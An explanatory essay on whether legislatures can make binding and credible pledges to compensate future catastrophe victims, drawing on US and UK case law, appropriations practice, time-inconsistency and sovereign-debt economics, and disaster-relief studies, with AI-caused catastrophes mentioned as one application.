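# Can a Legislature Bind Future Governments to Compensate Catastrophe Victims?

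## What a compensation pledge is and how it can fail

A compensation pledge is a statement in a statute that the state will pay, or will act to pay, people harmed by a future disaster. Governments make such pledges about risks too large for private insurance. American law contains one for nuclear accidents, and a legislature could make the same kind of promise about catastrophes caused by AI systems. A pledge can fail because later legislators usually have to find the money, years or decades after the promise was made. They may want to spend it on something else, and they have the same power to change the law as their predecessors had.

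Suppose an accident at an industrial plant does $90 billion of damage to the surrounding region. The plant's operator and its insurers can pay $48 billion. A statute passed twenty years earlier requires the government to ensure that the victims are compensated for the rest. Most of the legislators who voted for the statute have left office, and none of them set any money aside. A compensation pledge like this one raises the question of whether the victims will receive the other $42 billion.

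The sums in this imaginary plant example are realistic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), media reports put the damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan above $90 billion. For a similar accident at three American reactors, the industry's liability would be capped at $47.8 billion.

### From promise to payment

That stopping point is a liability cap, a legal limit on the total that those responsible for an accident have to pay. For an accident at a single large American power reactor, the cap is about $16.3 billion. A cap on its own leaves victims uncompensated for losses above the limit. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal liability. The US Department of Energy gives one to the contractors that operate its nuclear sites, so if an accident harms people nearby, federal money ultimately covers what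 the contractor owes them. An indemnity helps victims indirectly, because the government's promise is to the contractor.

Paying victims from public funds requires an appropriation, a law that allows officials to draw money from the treasury. For example, Congress appropriated $7.375 billion for people injured or made ill by the attacks of September 11, 2001 and for the families of the dead, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *Notice Of Inquiry And Determination Of Funding Insufficiency* (2019). Under the US Constitution, no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation, even if another law clearly establishes that the government owes it.

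The Supreme Court, in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), described the usual route to payment in four steps. Congress passes a statute creating a programme, passes an act authorising appropriations for it, and then enacts the appropriation itself. After that, the responsible agency begins to take on debts. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that an authorisation provides no funding by itself. It clears the way, under House and Senate rules, for a later vote on the money. Many American statutes contain the phrase "authorized to be appropriated", some with no limit on the amount, and a victim might reasonably mistake this for a funded promise.

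Congress can also depart from this sequence by writing into the first statute that the government "shall pay" a certain sum, which creates a debt without providing the money to pay it.

Once the legislature appropriates money, officials examine claims and pay them, but they have no power to promise more than the statute allows. Charles Richmond, a former Navy employee, asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn while drawing a federal benefit. They gave him wrong information, he earned too much, and the government withheld six months of payments. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Treasury could pay only what a statute authorised, whatever officials had told him. So if a cabinet secretary tours a disaster area and promises full compensation, that promise does not by itself give victims a legal right to payment.

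A claimant who goes unpaid may go to court, but under sovereign immunity, people can sue the state only where it has consented. In the United States, that consent comes from Congress. For example, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows someone injured by a careless driver in a federal vehicle to sue the government. Without that act, the injured person could not sue the government even if the driver was negligent.

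Winning in court usually solves the problem of appropriation too. Since 1956 the United States has had a Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that pays most court judgments against the government without a new vote. Congress at first limited it to judgments of $100,000 or less, and removed the limit in 1977. But the fund does not pay where another source of money exists for the award, even if that source is too small, as the Bureau of the Fiscal Service explains in *Judgment Fund*. A legislature that sets up a modest compensation fund for disaster victims might therefore accidentally cut them off from a larger one.

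### Binding and credible

A pledge is binding if someone can get the money through a court even when the current government does not want to pay. It is credible if people have good reason to expect payment, whether or not a court could order it. Pledges are often both binding and credible, but American history has clear cases of each without the other.

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most people with a money claim against the United States had to petition Congress. John Quincy Adams, a former president then serving in the House, complained that private claims took up half of its time. Congress granted relief to only about 6 percent of petitioners, often after years of delay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements* (2025). In 1863 Congress transferred contract claims to a court, and it later transferred most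 other claims that did not involve wrongful injury. For decades afterwards, each judgment still needed an appropriation, which Congress could refuse but almost never did. A 1933 study found that Congress had funded all but 15 judgments in the preceding 70 years.

Claimants who held one of those judgments could not force payment, but they had very little reason to doubt they would be paid. Legislators had neglected most of the earlier petitioners for decades, yet they paid almost automatically once an impartial body had fixed the amount. Some of this difference must come from the claims themselves, since the court had already rejected the weak ones.

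A government can also acknowledge a debt and still not pay it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created new markets for health insurance, and nobody knew how much the customers' care would cost. To attract insurers, Congress promised to share their losses for the first three years, 2014 to 2016. The law stated that the government "shall pay" plans that lost more than a set amount. The losses far exceeded the gains that other insurers had to share, leaving the government more than $12 billion short. The health department acknowledged throughout that it owed the full sum but did not pay it, and in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had suspended the debt.

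Hardly anyone had good reason to count on the money that year, and an insurer would have been wise to write it off. In April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled, with one dissent, that the government had been legally bound to pay the full amount all along and that the insurers could sue for it.

### Promises to companies and promises to victims

The insurers had advantages that disaster victims lack. They knew when Congress made the promise that it applied to them. They could read the terms, hire lawyers, and stay out of the new markets or charge more if they distrusted the government. Being able to stay out or charge more gives companies some leverage, because the state will want insurers or reactor builders again. The nuclear industry still treats the cap on its liability as a condition of building any new American reactor. Pauline Newman, one of the appeals judges who sided with the insurers,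 made the same point about reputation when she warned that the ruling against them would undermine "the reliability of dealings with the government".

When a legislature makes a pledge to future victims, nobody knows who they will be, and some may not yet be born. They cannot bargain over the wording or decline the risk if the terms are poor. If a later legislature weakens the pledge in a year without a catastrophe, no identifiable person immediately loses anything, so there is nobody in particular to object.

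The law can widen this gap. During the First World War the United States sold its soldiers insurance against death and total disability, at premiums that didn't cover the extra cost of war risks, which the government bore. It also granted veterans pensions and disability allowances, for which they paid nothing. In March 1933, short of revenue in the Depression, Congress repealed the laws behind both the insurance and the grants in the Economy Act. Beneficiaries of two policies sued, and in *Lynch v. United States* (1934) the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to cancel the policies. The Court reasoned that the policies were contracts, for which the soldiers had paid premiums, and that the Constitution protects a valid contract as property. It considered pensions and allowances gratuities, which Congress could withdraw at any time.

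That distinction rested on the contract. Need and merit played no part, since largely the same people held both benefits. Future disaster victims sign nothing and pay no premium, which puts them closer to the pensioners than to the policyholders. A statute can also create an enforceable claim, and the health insurers won on the wording of one. But they won partly because Congress had never repealed that statute, and a later legislature may repeal a pledge to victims.

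After the disaster, the victims are identifiable and can organise, which may give them more political weight than any company. By then, though, the terms of the pledge are fixed, and the victims are asking for a change.

### Five ways a pledge can fail

The most direct way for a pledge to fail is repeal, which can take effect quickly. The Economy Act continued payments under the old pension laws only until the end of the third month after the month of enactment. Repeal is at least public, because legislators have to vote for it, and after a disaster the people expecting the money would see them do it.

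It is easier to leave the statute alone and not appropriate the money. In the health insurers' case, the profitable plans owed the government $362 million for 2014, and the government owed the unprofitable ones $2.87 billion. Congress left the promise in place but added a sentence to the annual spending bill that barred the responsible agency from using that bill's funds for these payments. It did the same in each of the next two years. If a pledge names no source of money, as is true of the American nuclear pledge, Congress can withhold payment by doing nothing.

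Sometimes the legislature does provide the money and officials withhold it. The most direct method at present is the pocket rescission. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, explains in *What is a "Pocket Rescission" and is It Legal?* that a president does this by asking Congress to cancel funds so close to the end of the fiscal year that they expire before anyone can use them. A 1974 law lets the president hold back money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, and requires the president to release it after that if Congress has not agreed.

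In 2025 President Trump used the method to block $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The Supreme Court declined to intervene and gave considerable weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs, as Freking (2026) reported in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. According to *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (Executive Watch, 2026), a column critical of the administration, the order left open whether the method was lawful and rested on a finding that the plaintiffs probably could not sue. In September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump used it again on more than $800 million of domestic spending. The GAO concluded in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that the president had no power to hold the money until it expired, but its opinions do not bind the executive or the courts. The method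 depends on an expiry date, so money that remains available until spent is much harder to withhold this way.

Victims may also have no remedy in court. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, levees and floodwalls that the US Army Corps of Engineers had built around New Orleans gave way, and four-fifths of the city flooded. One lawsuit against the Corps led to about 489,000 claims, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lawsuit over Katrina levee breaks tossed*. The judge, Stanwood Duval, criticised the Corps severely but dismissed the case. Under the Flood Control Act of 1928, the United States bears "no liability of any kind" for flood damage. In 2009 Duval ruled that the act did not bar claims by residents whose flooding came from a badly maintained shipping channel, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2012. The following year Duval wrote that the Corps had "virtually absolute immunity",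 however negligent its work, as Insurance Journal (2013) reported. Even without the 1928 act, the residents would have had to overcome an exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act for officials' policy choices. *Flood Damage Related to Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (Brougher, 2011) found that courts usually read this exception broadly enough to include the negligent design of flood defences.

Immunity can defeat even people who have a pledge, which the New Orleans residents did not. In *Lynch*, the Supreme Court protected the soldiers' policies but added that Congress could withdraw its consent to lawsuits over them at any time, leaving the holders still owed the money but unable to sue for it.

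The last failure is shrinkage, in which the government keeps paying but victims receive less than the pledge led them to expect. Delay and inflation both have this effect. At 3 percent annual inflation, a fixed sum loses about 45 percent of its purchasing power in twenty years. Legislators can also narrow eligibility. After the Civil War, Congress barred anyone who had supported the rebellion from being paid on certain claims, and the Supreme Court upheld the restriction.

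A pledge backed by a fixed sum can shrink without any new decision by the legislature. By the end of January 2019, the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund had awarded $5 billion of its $7.375 billion, and claims were arriving faster than its managers had expected. The special master, Rupa Bhattacharyya, announced that future payments would fall by 50 to 70 percent, NY1 reported in *9/11 fund running out of money for those with illnesses* (2019). The law did not allow the fund to spend more than Congress had appropriated. The cuts applied to every claim still awaiting a decision, including those filed long before. "Everything we were told and promised is now going to be cut in half," said Bridget Gormley, whose father had died of a cancer linked to the attacks. That July, Congress passed a bill to provide whatever money approved claims required and to keep the fund open to new claims until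 October 2090. By early September, the fund had restored $193.7 million to people whose awards it had cut, Bhattacharyya announced in *Message from Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya* (2019).

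## Why governments break promises to pay, and why they pay without promising

In 2019 Congress rescued the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, though no law required it to. At the same time, the government was fighting in court to avoid paying the large sums it had promised the health insurers. Economists have a theory for each kind of behaviour, and the two theories give opposite predictions about a compensation pledge.

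### How a sensible promise stops being worth keeping

The theory of broken promises starts from time inconsistency, in which the policy that was best to announce is no longer the one the government prefers when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this can happen even to a government with no obvious faults. They assumed that everyone agrees on what policy should achieve, that this aim never changes, and that officials know what effects their decisions will have and when. They also assumed that people outside government base their choices today partly on roughly correct expectations of what the government will do later, and that whenever officials have to act, they choose whatever is best from that point on.

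The trouble comes from that last assumption. Take two periods. In the first, people make a choice, x₁, after working out which policy, π₂, the government will adopt in the second. By the second period x₁ lies in the past, so officials consider only what π₂ will do from then on. It affects social welfare, S, directly, and it also affects welfare through people's later choice, x₂. Officials settle on the policy at which

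∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

A government that could fix π₂ at the start, and be believed, would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

Here ∂x₁/∂π₂ measures how much the expected policy changes people's earlier choices, and the bracket measures how much those choices matter to welfare. Unless one of these is zero, officials in the second period will choose a different policy from the one that was best to announce. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" when officials choose it afresh in each period. The consistent policy generally gives a worse result, by the government's own standard, than a commitment would.

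The imaginary plant that did $90 billion of damage fits this pattern. Suppose it brings the country $20 billion of benefits over its life, and the people living nearby will accept it only if they expect full compensation. Suppose also that the accident, which would leave $42 billion uncovered, has a one in a hundred chance of happening. When the legislature makes its pledge, the expected cost is $420 million, far less than the $20 billion of benefits. After the accident, the cost is $42 billion. By then the promise has served its purpose, because the plant has already run for twenty years with the neighbours' consent and refusing to pay will not undo that. A pledge meant to attract an industry has likewise served its purpose once the companies have sunk their money in buildings and equipment.

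Even far-sighted legislators may break the pledge at this point. In Kydland and Prescott's model, which explicitly does not rely on myopia, officials consider the whole future, but nothing makes them count how expectations of their decision affected people's earlier choices. The model also assumes that officials' aims stay fixed, but in a real legislature a later majority may break a promise because it cares about other things.

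A government may still choose to pay. Compensation moves money from taxpayers to people who may have lost their homes, and a government that cares about both groups may well want to provide it. But it will decide based on people's needs at the time, and their past reliance on the pledge gives it no additional reason to pay.

### Reputation as a reason to pay

Kydland and Prescott also discussed patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but they thought few people would seriously recommend withdrawing patent protection at that point. An obvious reason for restraint is that governments want more inventions. Breaking a promise harms a government that will need people to trust it again.

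Economists who study what a government loses by breaking a promise to pay have looked most closely at government borrowing, because lenders, like disaster victims, often have little recourse in court against a state. In *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) asked why poor countries repay foreign banks. In their simplest example, a country's income alternates between low and high years. The country borrows in low years and repays in high ones, which keeps its people's consumption fairly steady. If it defaults, it keeps the money it owed, but nobody lends to it again, so it has to get through later low years without credit.

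The gain from defaulting grows with the size of the debt, while the loss depends on how badly the country will need credit in the future. Well-informed lenders will therefore lend only up to the point where the gain equals the loss. A country whose income varies more has more to lose from being shut out of credit, so lenders can safely lend it more.

Exclusion from credit markets deters only a government that expects to borrow again. A government that plans to borrow for some years and then never again will repudiate its debt as soon as its payments to lenders exceed its new loans. Lenders who foresee this will not lend to it. Eaton and Gersovitz thought such one-time borrowers were unusual, but a state that has pledged to pay for a very rare disaster looks much more like one of them than like a typical borrower.

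Access to credit is worth much more to a government that expects to use it often. In a rough calculation with a discount rate of 3 percent a year, access used in half of all years is worth about 17 times as much as a single use. Access that a government expects to use once a century is worth about a third of a single use, so the government would sacrifice very little to keep it.

The comparison with borrowing slightly understates a government's reasons to keep a pledge. Payment may fall due once a century, but the state benefits from being believed every time a company builds a plant, or a town accepts one, because of the pledge. A government planning thirty more reactors might pay the victims of the first accident to save the programme. But a serious accident could end the programme anyway, and companies deciding whether to build will mostly care whether the government keeps its promises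 to companies. A legislature could leave the liability cap in place, break its promise to the victims, and still keep industry's trust.

People living near the next proposed site would have the most reason to notice a broken pledge, but they would have little history to judge by. Banks can examine decades of repayments, whereas a pledge that falls due once a century has no record for most of the time it is in force. The politicians who break it will probably have retired before another government needs the public to trust a similar promise.

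A disaster that exceeds a liability cap may well also reduce national income and tax revenue, so compensation would come due when the government could least easily pay it. Eaton and Gersovitz expected default to be most tempting when a country's income is low, because that is when it most needs the money for other things. During the Great Depression, most governments of poor countries defaulted on their foreign debts. At the end of 1935, 77 percent by value of the Latin American dollar loans held in the United States were in default on interest.

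Even for ordinary borrowing, reputation may be weaker than Eaton and Gersovitz supposed. In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1988) observed that a country that defaults can still save. Suppose its debt is as large a share of its expected future income as it will ever be. Instead of making the next repayment, the country could use the money to buy a contract from foreign investors that pays out in bad years. It pays in advance, so the investors do not need to trust it. Bulow and Rogoff proved that a series of such contracts can protect the country at least as well as continued borrowing, for no more money. The country would therefore default, and lenders, foreseeing this, would not lend on reputation alone. On their account, countries repay because creditors can hurt them directly, for example by seizing assets abroad or obstructing trade.

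Their proof applies to a small country that can hold assets abroad and deal with many competing investors, so it carries over only loosely to a compensation pledge, but the reasoning is suggestive. A government that has let victims down and now wants consent for a new plant could put money into a trust before construction starts. The neighbours could then check the balance instead of relying on a promise. A bad reputation would therefore cost this government at most the extra expense of paying in advance.

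Bulow and Rogoff accepted that a default might harm a country in other ways, for example by setting off a trade war, and that fear of this could support debt up to the size of the harm. The nearest equivalent for disaster victims would be that breaking a pledge to them might alarm bondholders, who could take it as a warning about their own money. If bondholders regard disaster victims as a special case, this gives the victims little protection.

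### Why governments find it hard to refuse

Governments often want to spend money after a disaster, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. In Kydland and Prescott's best-known example, it would be better if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. A government could keep people away by announcing that it will never build these defences, if people believed it. But people build houses there anyway because they expect the government to protect them once enough of them have moved in, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

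This is also time inconsistency, but here the government said it would not spend and then spent. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives "no flood relief, period" as an example of a rule that would bind officials. Most legislators would probably break it if their constituents were stranded by a flood.

The economist James Buchanan named the general problem the Samaritan's dilemma in a 1975 essay. A Samaritan prefers to help someone in need whatever that person does, but also wants the person to make some effort. The person makes less effort because help will come anyway. The Samaritan could change this by refusing to help, but would then have to watch someone suffer. According to an essay in ProMarket, Buchanan was interested in the courage needed to refuse.

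Buchanan left open why the Samaritan helps. Later writers have often assumed altruism, but *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, a re-analysis of the model, found that the dilemma also requires the Samaritan to dislike helping someone who gives nothing in return. The motive matters when the Samaritan is a government, because legislators who pay out of sympathy may choose to help different people than those who pay to win votes.

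*Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy* (Coate, 1995) applies the problem to insurance. In the model, rich people care about poor people who face a possible loss, and the government gives the poor money on behalf of the rich. If the poor can spend the money as they like, they may go without insurance and count on charity after a loss, which is inefficient. The government can avoid this by giving them insurance instead of cash. A funded compensation pledge resembles that insurance because it settles before the disaster what the victims will receive.

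The neighbours of a dangerous plant can do little to prevent an accident, so the concern is that the operator will be careless. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, applies this argument to companies that develop AI systems. Trout writes that governments cannot credibly commit to letting a critical industry fail or to denying relief to the victims of a major disaster, so they carry the risk even if they have never passed a law about it. Trout proposes that governments charge developers for this risk through a compulsory insurance programme. Trout makes an exception for existential risks, because in such a catastrophe the government itself would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it owed.

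Companies that expect the state to step in have less reason to take care or to buy insurance, an effect known as charity hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, attributes it to governments acting as insurer of last resort without charging for it. One of Trout's examples is the 2008 financial crisis, when some banks had grown too big for governments to let them fail.

Trout's evidence is mixed on whether an explicit pledge would make companies even more careless. The American programmes for terrorism and nuclear risk charged roughly flat rates, so nobody got a discount for being careful, and there are signs that the terrorism programme made insurers less cautious. But both programmes led companies to carry more private insurance, because they would accept more of the risk once they had a predictable backstop above it. An open promise with conditions may therefore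 do less harm than an unspoken one. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and has an interest in more insurance, although it did not fund the research.

In both papers, Trout takes it as widely accepted that governments cannot refuse relief, but does not test this claim. Even if the claim is true, it means only that some help will arrive. Victims also need to know how much help there will be and whether they in particular will receive it.

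### How dependable unpromised relief is

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg 2007) examined whether television coverage affected US decisions to send relief after natural disasters abroad. It covered 5,212 disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, about one in five of which received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. Worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid, so simply comparing coverage with relief would not have shown whether one affected the other. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for other demands on news time that were unconnected with the disaster. One was the Olympic Games. The other was the general pressure for airtime, which they measured by the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three news segments, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster.

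A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to receive American government relief. It had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as a disaster at an ordinary time. A disaster in the busiest news periods had to kill nearly six times as many as one in the quietest. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks did not cover the storm, and its victims received no American relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a storm that killed 250 people in India appeared on television, and the American ambassador declared a disaster two days later.

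Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that news coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points for marginally newsworthy disasters, though with a wide margin of error. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because many would never have received relief and some would have received it regardless of coverage. They gave the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake as an example of the latter. A catastrophe that exhausted a liability cap would surely also bring relief regardless of coverage, so complete neglect is not the main danger for its victims.

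Coverage also depends heavily on the type of disaster, which is more worrying. For each person killed by a volcano, a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 to have the same chance of reaching the evening news. More recently, Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that reporting still favours earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. An explosion at a plant would get plenty of attention, but people who developed cancer fifteen years later might get little, as famine victims do.

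Foreign victims cannot vote in American elections, and the initial sums were small. Until 2002, an ambassador who declared a disaster could immediately commit only $25,000. Eisensee and Strömberg thought the media might have less influence over domestic relief, because people have more direct information about disasters at home, but they expected similar forces to affect it.

To study victims who do vote, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings from one election to the next, and disaster damage. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one vote for every $27,000 spent.

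Voters rewarded the president's party only for money that went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. The party did not measurably gain from grants to local governments for clearing debris or from spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

These results give disaster victims some reason for confidence, since compensation is the kind of direct payment that voters reward. They may also help explain why legislators make pledges without setting money aside. Healy and Malhotra did not study reserve funds, but a reserve has the same political drawback as a levee, because taxpayers pay now and any benefit comes years later.

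However, relief covered only part of the damage, and the share varied widely. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, and federal relief averaged $3.05 billion, excluding loans. Relief came to about 6 cents per dollar of damage in the three years before the 1992 election and 59 cents in those before the 2004 election. When damage in a county rose by 10 percent, relief there rose by only about 0.7 percent on average. That estimate is rough, because more than half of the county records show no relief, but it is far from proportional compensation. Politics also affected the amounts. A county received about 1.8 percent more relief for each additional percentage point of its vote that the president's party had won at the previous election.

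In those years, an American family could reasonably have expected the federal government to do something after a flood, but no bank would have lent against that expectation.

### A model of the decision

A simple model can accommodate both the broken promise and the unpromised payment. Let L be the loss that victims have suffered beyond what the responsible company can pay. Let c be the cost to the government of raising one dollar, including the resentment and economic damage that taxes cause. Let b be the political gain from paying one dollar to victims, and let R be the fixed cost of breaking a promise, in lost reputation, legal trouble and public anger. All of these are in dollars or their equivalent. The government pays if

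(c − b) × L ≤ R

The left-hand side is the net cost of paying, and the right-hand side is the cost of refusing. Suppose that c is 1.3, b is 0.8 and R is $100 billion. Each dollar paid then leaves the government 50 cents worse off, and it will honour its pledge for losses of up to $200 billion. Covering the imaginary plant's $42 billion would cost it a net $21 billion, so it would pay those victims. Covering a loss of $300 billion would cost a net $150 billion, so it would break its pledge. If b is instead 1.4, each dollar paid leaves the government 10 cents better off, and it pays without any promise.

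| Situation | c | b | R | Losses the government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge, moderate political gain | 1.3 | 0.8 | $100 billion | Up to $200 billion |
| No pledge, moderate political gain | 1.3 | 0.8 | None | None |
| Pledge, money harder to raise | 1.8 | 0.8 | $100 billion | Up to $100 billion |
| With or without a pledge, high political gain | 1.3 | 1.4 | Any | All |

These numbers are illustrative. Healy and Malhotra's $27,000 a vote can't be used for b, because it doesn't measure what a vote is worth to a government in dollars. If R is fixed, a pledge is least reliable for the largest disasters, where people most need it. The pledge in the third row is even less reliable if c rises, as it probably will when a government has to find hundreds of billions of dollars during an emergency.

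The result changes if R grows with the number of victims, as it might if each unpaid person can vote, sue or appear on television. Suppose each victim has lost $500,000. Paying one of them costs the government a net $250,000, so with R fixed at $100 billion it will pay up to 400,000 people. If every unpaid victim adds $150,000 to R, the government will pay up to a million people, and the largest loss it covers rises from $200 billion to $500 billion. If every unpaid victim adds $250,000 or more, the government keeps its promise however many victims there are. Victims who live abroad, or who will not fall ill for another decade, probably add much less.

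The assumption that b is the same for every dollar is also doubtful. The first payments, to people the whole country has just seen lose their homes, probably earn a government far more goodwill than the last payments needed to make those people whole. Suppose b is 1.4 for the first $10 billion of the plant's $42 billion and 0.8 for the rest. Without a pledge, the victims get $10 billion. Paying the other $32 billion would cost the government a net $16 billion, so it will pay only if breaking its promise would cost at least that much. In this example, Trout is right that the government cannot refuse relief, but compensation for most of the loss still depends on the pledge.

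Legislators writing a pledge have little control over what it will cost to raise money in twenty years or how much voters will sympathize with the victims, but they have more influence over R. The most direct way to increase R would be to forbid later legislatures from changing the law.

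## The rule that one legislature cannot bind the next

In Britain and the United States, a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by a simple majority, even if the statute declares that nobody may ever repeal it. Such a declaration is an attempt at entrenchment, which means making a law harder for later legislatures to repeal or change than an ordinary law. Adding the words "no future legislature may amend this section" to a compensation pledge would give it no extra legal protection.

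English lawyers had settled on this rule before the United States existed. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s became a standard textbook in Britain and America, reasoned that Parliament is sovereign and so has no superior on earth. If an old law could bind a new Parliament, the Parliament that passed it would be its superior. Parliament had already acted on this idea. A law of 1694 limited each Parliament to three years, and in 1716 the sitting Parliament extended the limit, including its own term, to seven.

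In 1885 the jurist A. V. Dicey made the rule part of the wider doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, under which Parliament can make or unmake any law. He acknowledged that earlier Parliaments had tried to bind their successors, but wrote that "the endeavour has always ended in failure" (quoted in University of London, *Constitutional statutes*, 2015). In his view the Act of Union with Scotland, which created Great Britain, had no higher status than the Dentists Act 1878. The American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2002) draw the opposite lesson from the same history in *Legislative Entrenchment*. Parliament did override parts of the union in the nineteenth century, but those parts had by then lasted longer than many constitutions.

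### What American courts forbid and allow

In 1846 Ohio created Mahoning County and offered to establish its seat "permanently" in the town of Canfield if the residents put up a $5,000 bond and donated some land. The residents did both, and built a courthouse that cost more than $10,000. In 1874 the legislature agreed to move the seat to Youngstown if the county's voters approved. A majority did, and the people of Canfield sued.

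The US Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879). It held that the location of courts is a matter of public government, over which every legislature has the same power as its predecessors. No legislature could bargain that power away, because each one must be able to deal with the circumstances of its own time.

The Court added that the residents would have lost even if Ohio had been able to make such a contract. The state had promised to establish the seat permanently, and it did so when it put the seat in Canfield intending it to stay, but it had never promised to keep it there. The justices read the promise this narrowly because, in a claim against a state, "doubt is fatal to the claim". They also said that a state can take back a gratuity whenever it likes, a principle the Court later applied to veterans' pensions in *Lynch*. Both points weaken disaster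 victims' claims to compensation.

In 1890 Congress "perpetually dedicated" land in Washington as Rock Creek Park and authorised charges on neighbouring landowners whose property would benefit. About forty years later, the city's commissioners decided to build a fire station in the park, and neighbours sued to stop them. In *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), the Supreme Court allowed the fire station. The justices discussed the rule against binding successors, but Posner and Vermeule think they avoided applying it by giving the statute a strained reading.

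A legislature can, however, give people rights that its successors cannot freely cancel. In 1795 Georgia sold about 35 million acres to land companies for around 1.5 cents an acre, after the companies had bribed most of the legislators who voted for the sale. The next legislature cancelled the sale, but the companies had already resold some of the land. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that one legislature cannot limit the general lawmaking power of the next. But he held that although Georgia could repeal the 1795 law, it could not take back land already granted under it.

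Marshall relied partly on the contracts clause of the Constitution, which forbids states from passing laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". The clause does not apply to Congress, so the soldiers whose insurance Congress cancelled in 1933 had to rely instead on the Fifth Amendment's protection of property.

A state can sometimes override even a contract it was paid for. In 1867 Mississippi sold a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years, and a year later the state's new constitution banned lotteries. In *Stone v. Mississippi*, from the same term as *Newton*, the Supreme Court upheld the ban, reasoning that no legislature can bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. Under this reserved-powers doctrine, every legislature keeps certain powers whatever an earlier one agreed to, and anyone who contracts with the state takes the risk that it will use them.

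A promise to pay money usually falls outside the doctrine. In 1962 New York and New Jersey promised the bondholders of their joint port authority to limit its spending on passenger railways. Both states repealed the promise in 1974, hoping to get commuters out of their cars. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's repeal, partly because a state that binds itself financially does not give up its power to govern.

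A legislature's freedom to break a contract also matters less when the contract promises money. If the government breaks a contract to keep a courthouse in Canfield, a court may let it move the courthouse and award damages. If it breaks a contract to pay a family $500,000, the damages are roughly $500,000, so it has to pay what it promised anyway. A state could therefore give the plant's neighbours real protection by signing a contract with each household in return for a small payment. A general statute about future victims, whom nobody can yet identify, looks much more like the public laws in *Newton* than like a contract.

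### What a British pledge could secure

Britain has no contracts clause, and its best-known case on binding successors is about compensation. In 1920 the Minister of Health tried to acquire slum properties in Stepney, east London, by compulsory purchase. According to London Law Map's *Ellen Street Estates Ltd v Minister of Health* (2014), a leaseholder named Lithman did not object, because he expected compensation under a 1919 act. The purchase powers then lapsed, and the authorities had to make a new order. By that time the Housing Act 1925 had introduced less generous terms for slum property.

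The 1919 act guaranteed fair compensation and stated that provisions inconsistent with it would have no effect. The owners argued that this covered later acts as well. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 1934, holding that when two statutes conflict, the later one repeals the earlier by implication. The later act therefore prevailed, although it did not mention the 1919 act. Digestible Notes' *Implied Repeal and Constitutional Statutes* quotes Lord Justice Maugham's holding that it is "impossible for Parliament to enact" that a later statute cannot impliedly repeal an earlier one.

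Parliament can also cancel compensation after a court has ruled that the government owes it. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1964 that the Crown had to compensate the company. The following year Parliament passed the War Damage Act, which retrospectively abolished the right to such compensation, and the company received nothing under the ruling.

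European law later complicated Dicey's account. The European Communities Act 1972 gave European law effect in Britain, and in the *Factortame* litigation Spanish-owned fishing companies relied on that law to challenge a 1988 act that kept their boats off the British register. The House of Lords refused to apply the 1988 act. The 1972 Parliament had in effect constrained the 1988 Parliament, but only as long as later Parliaments kept the 1972 act. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 repealed it, as Oxford University Press's *Chapter 5 answers to self test questions* notes.

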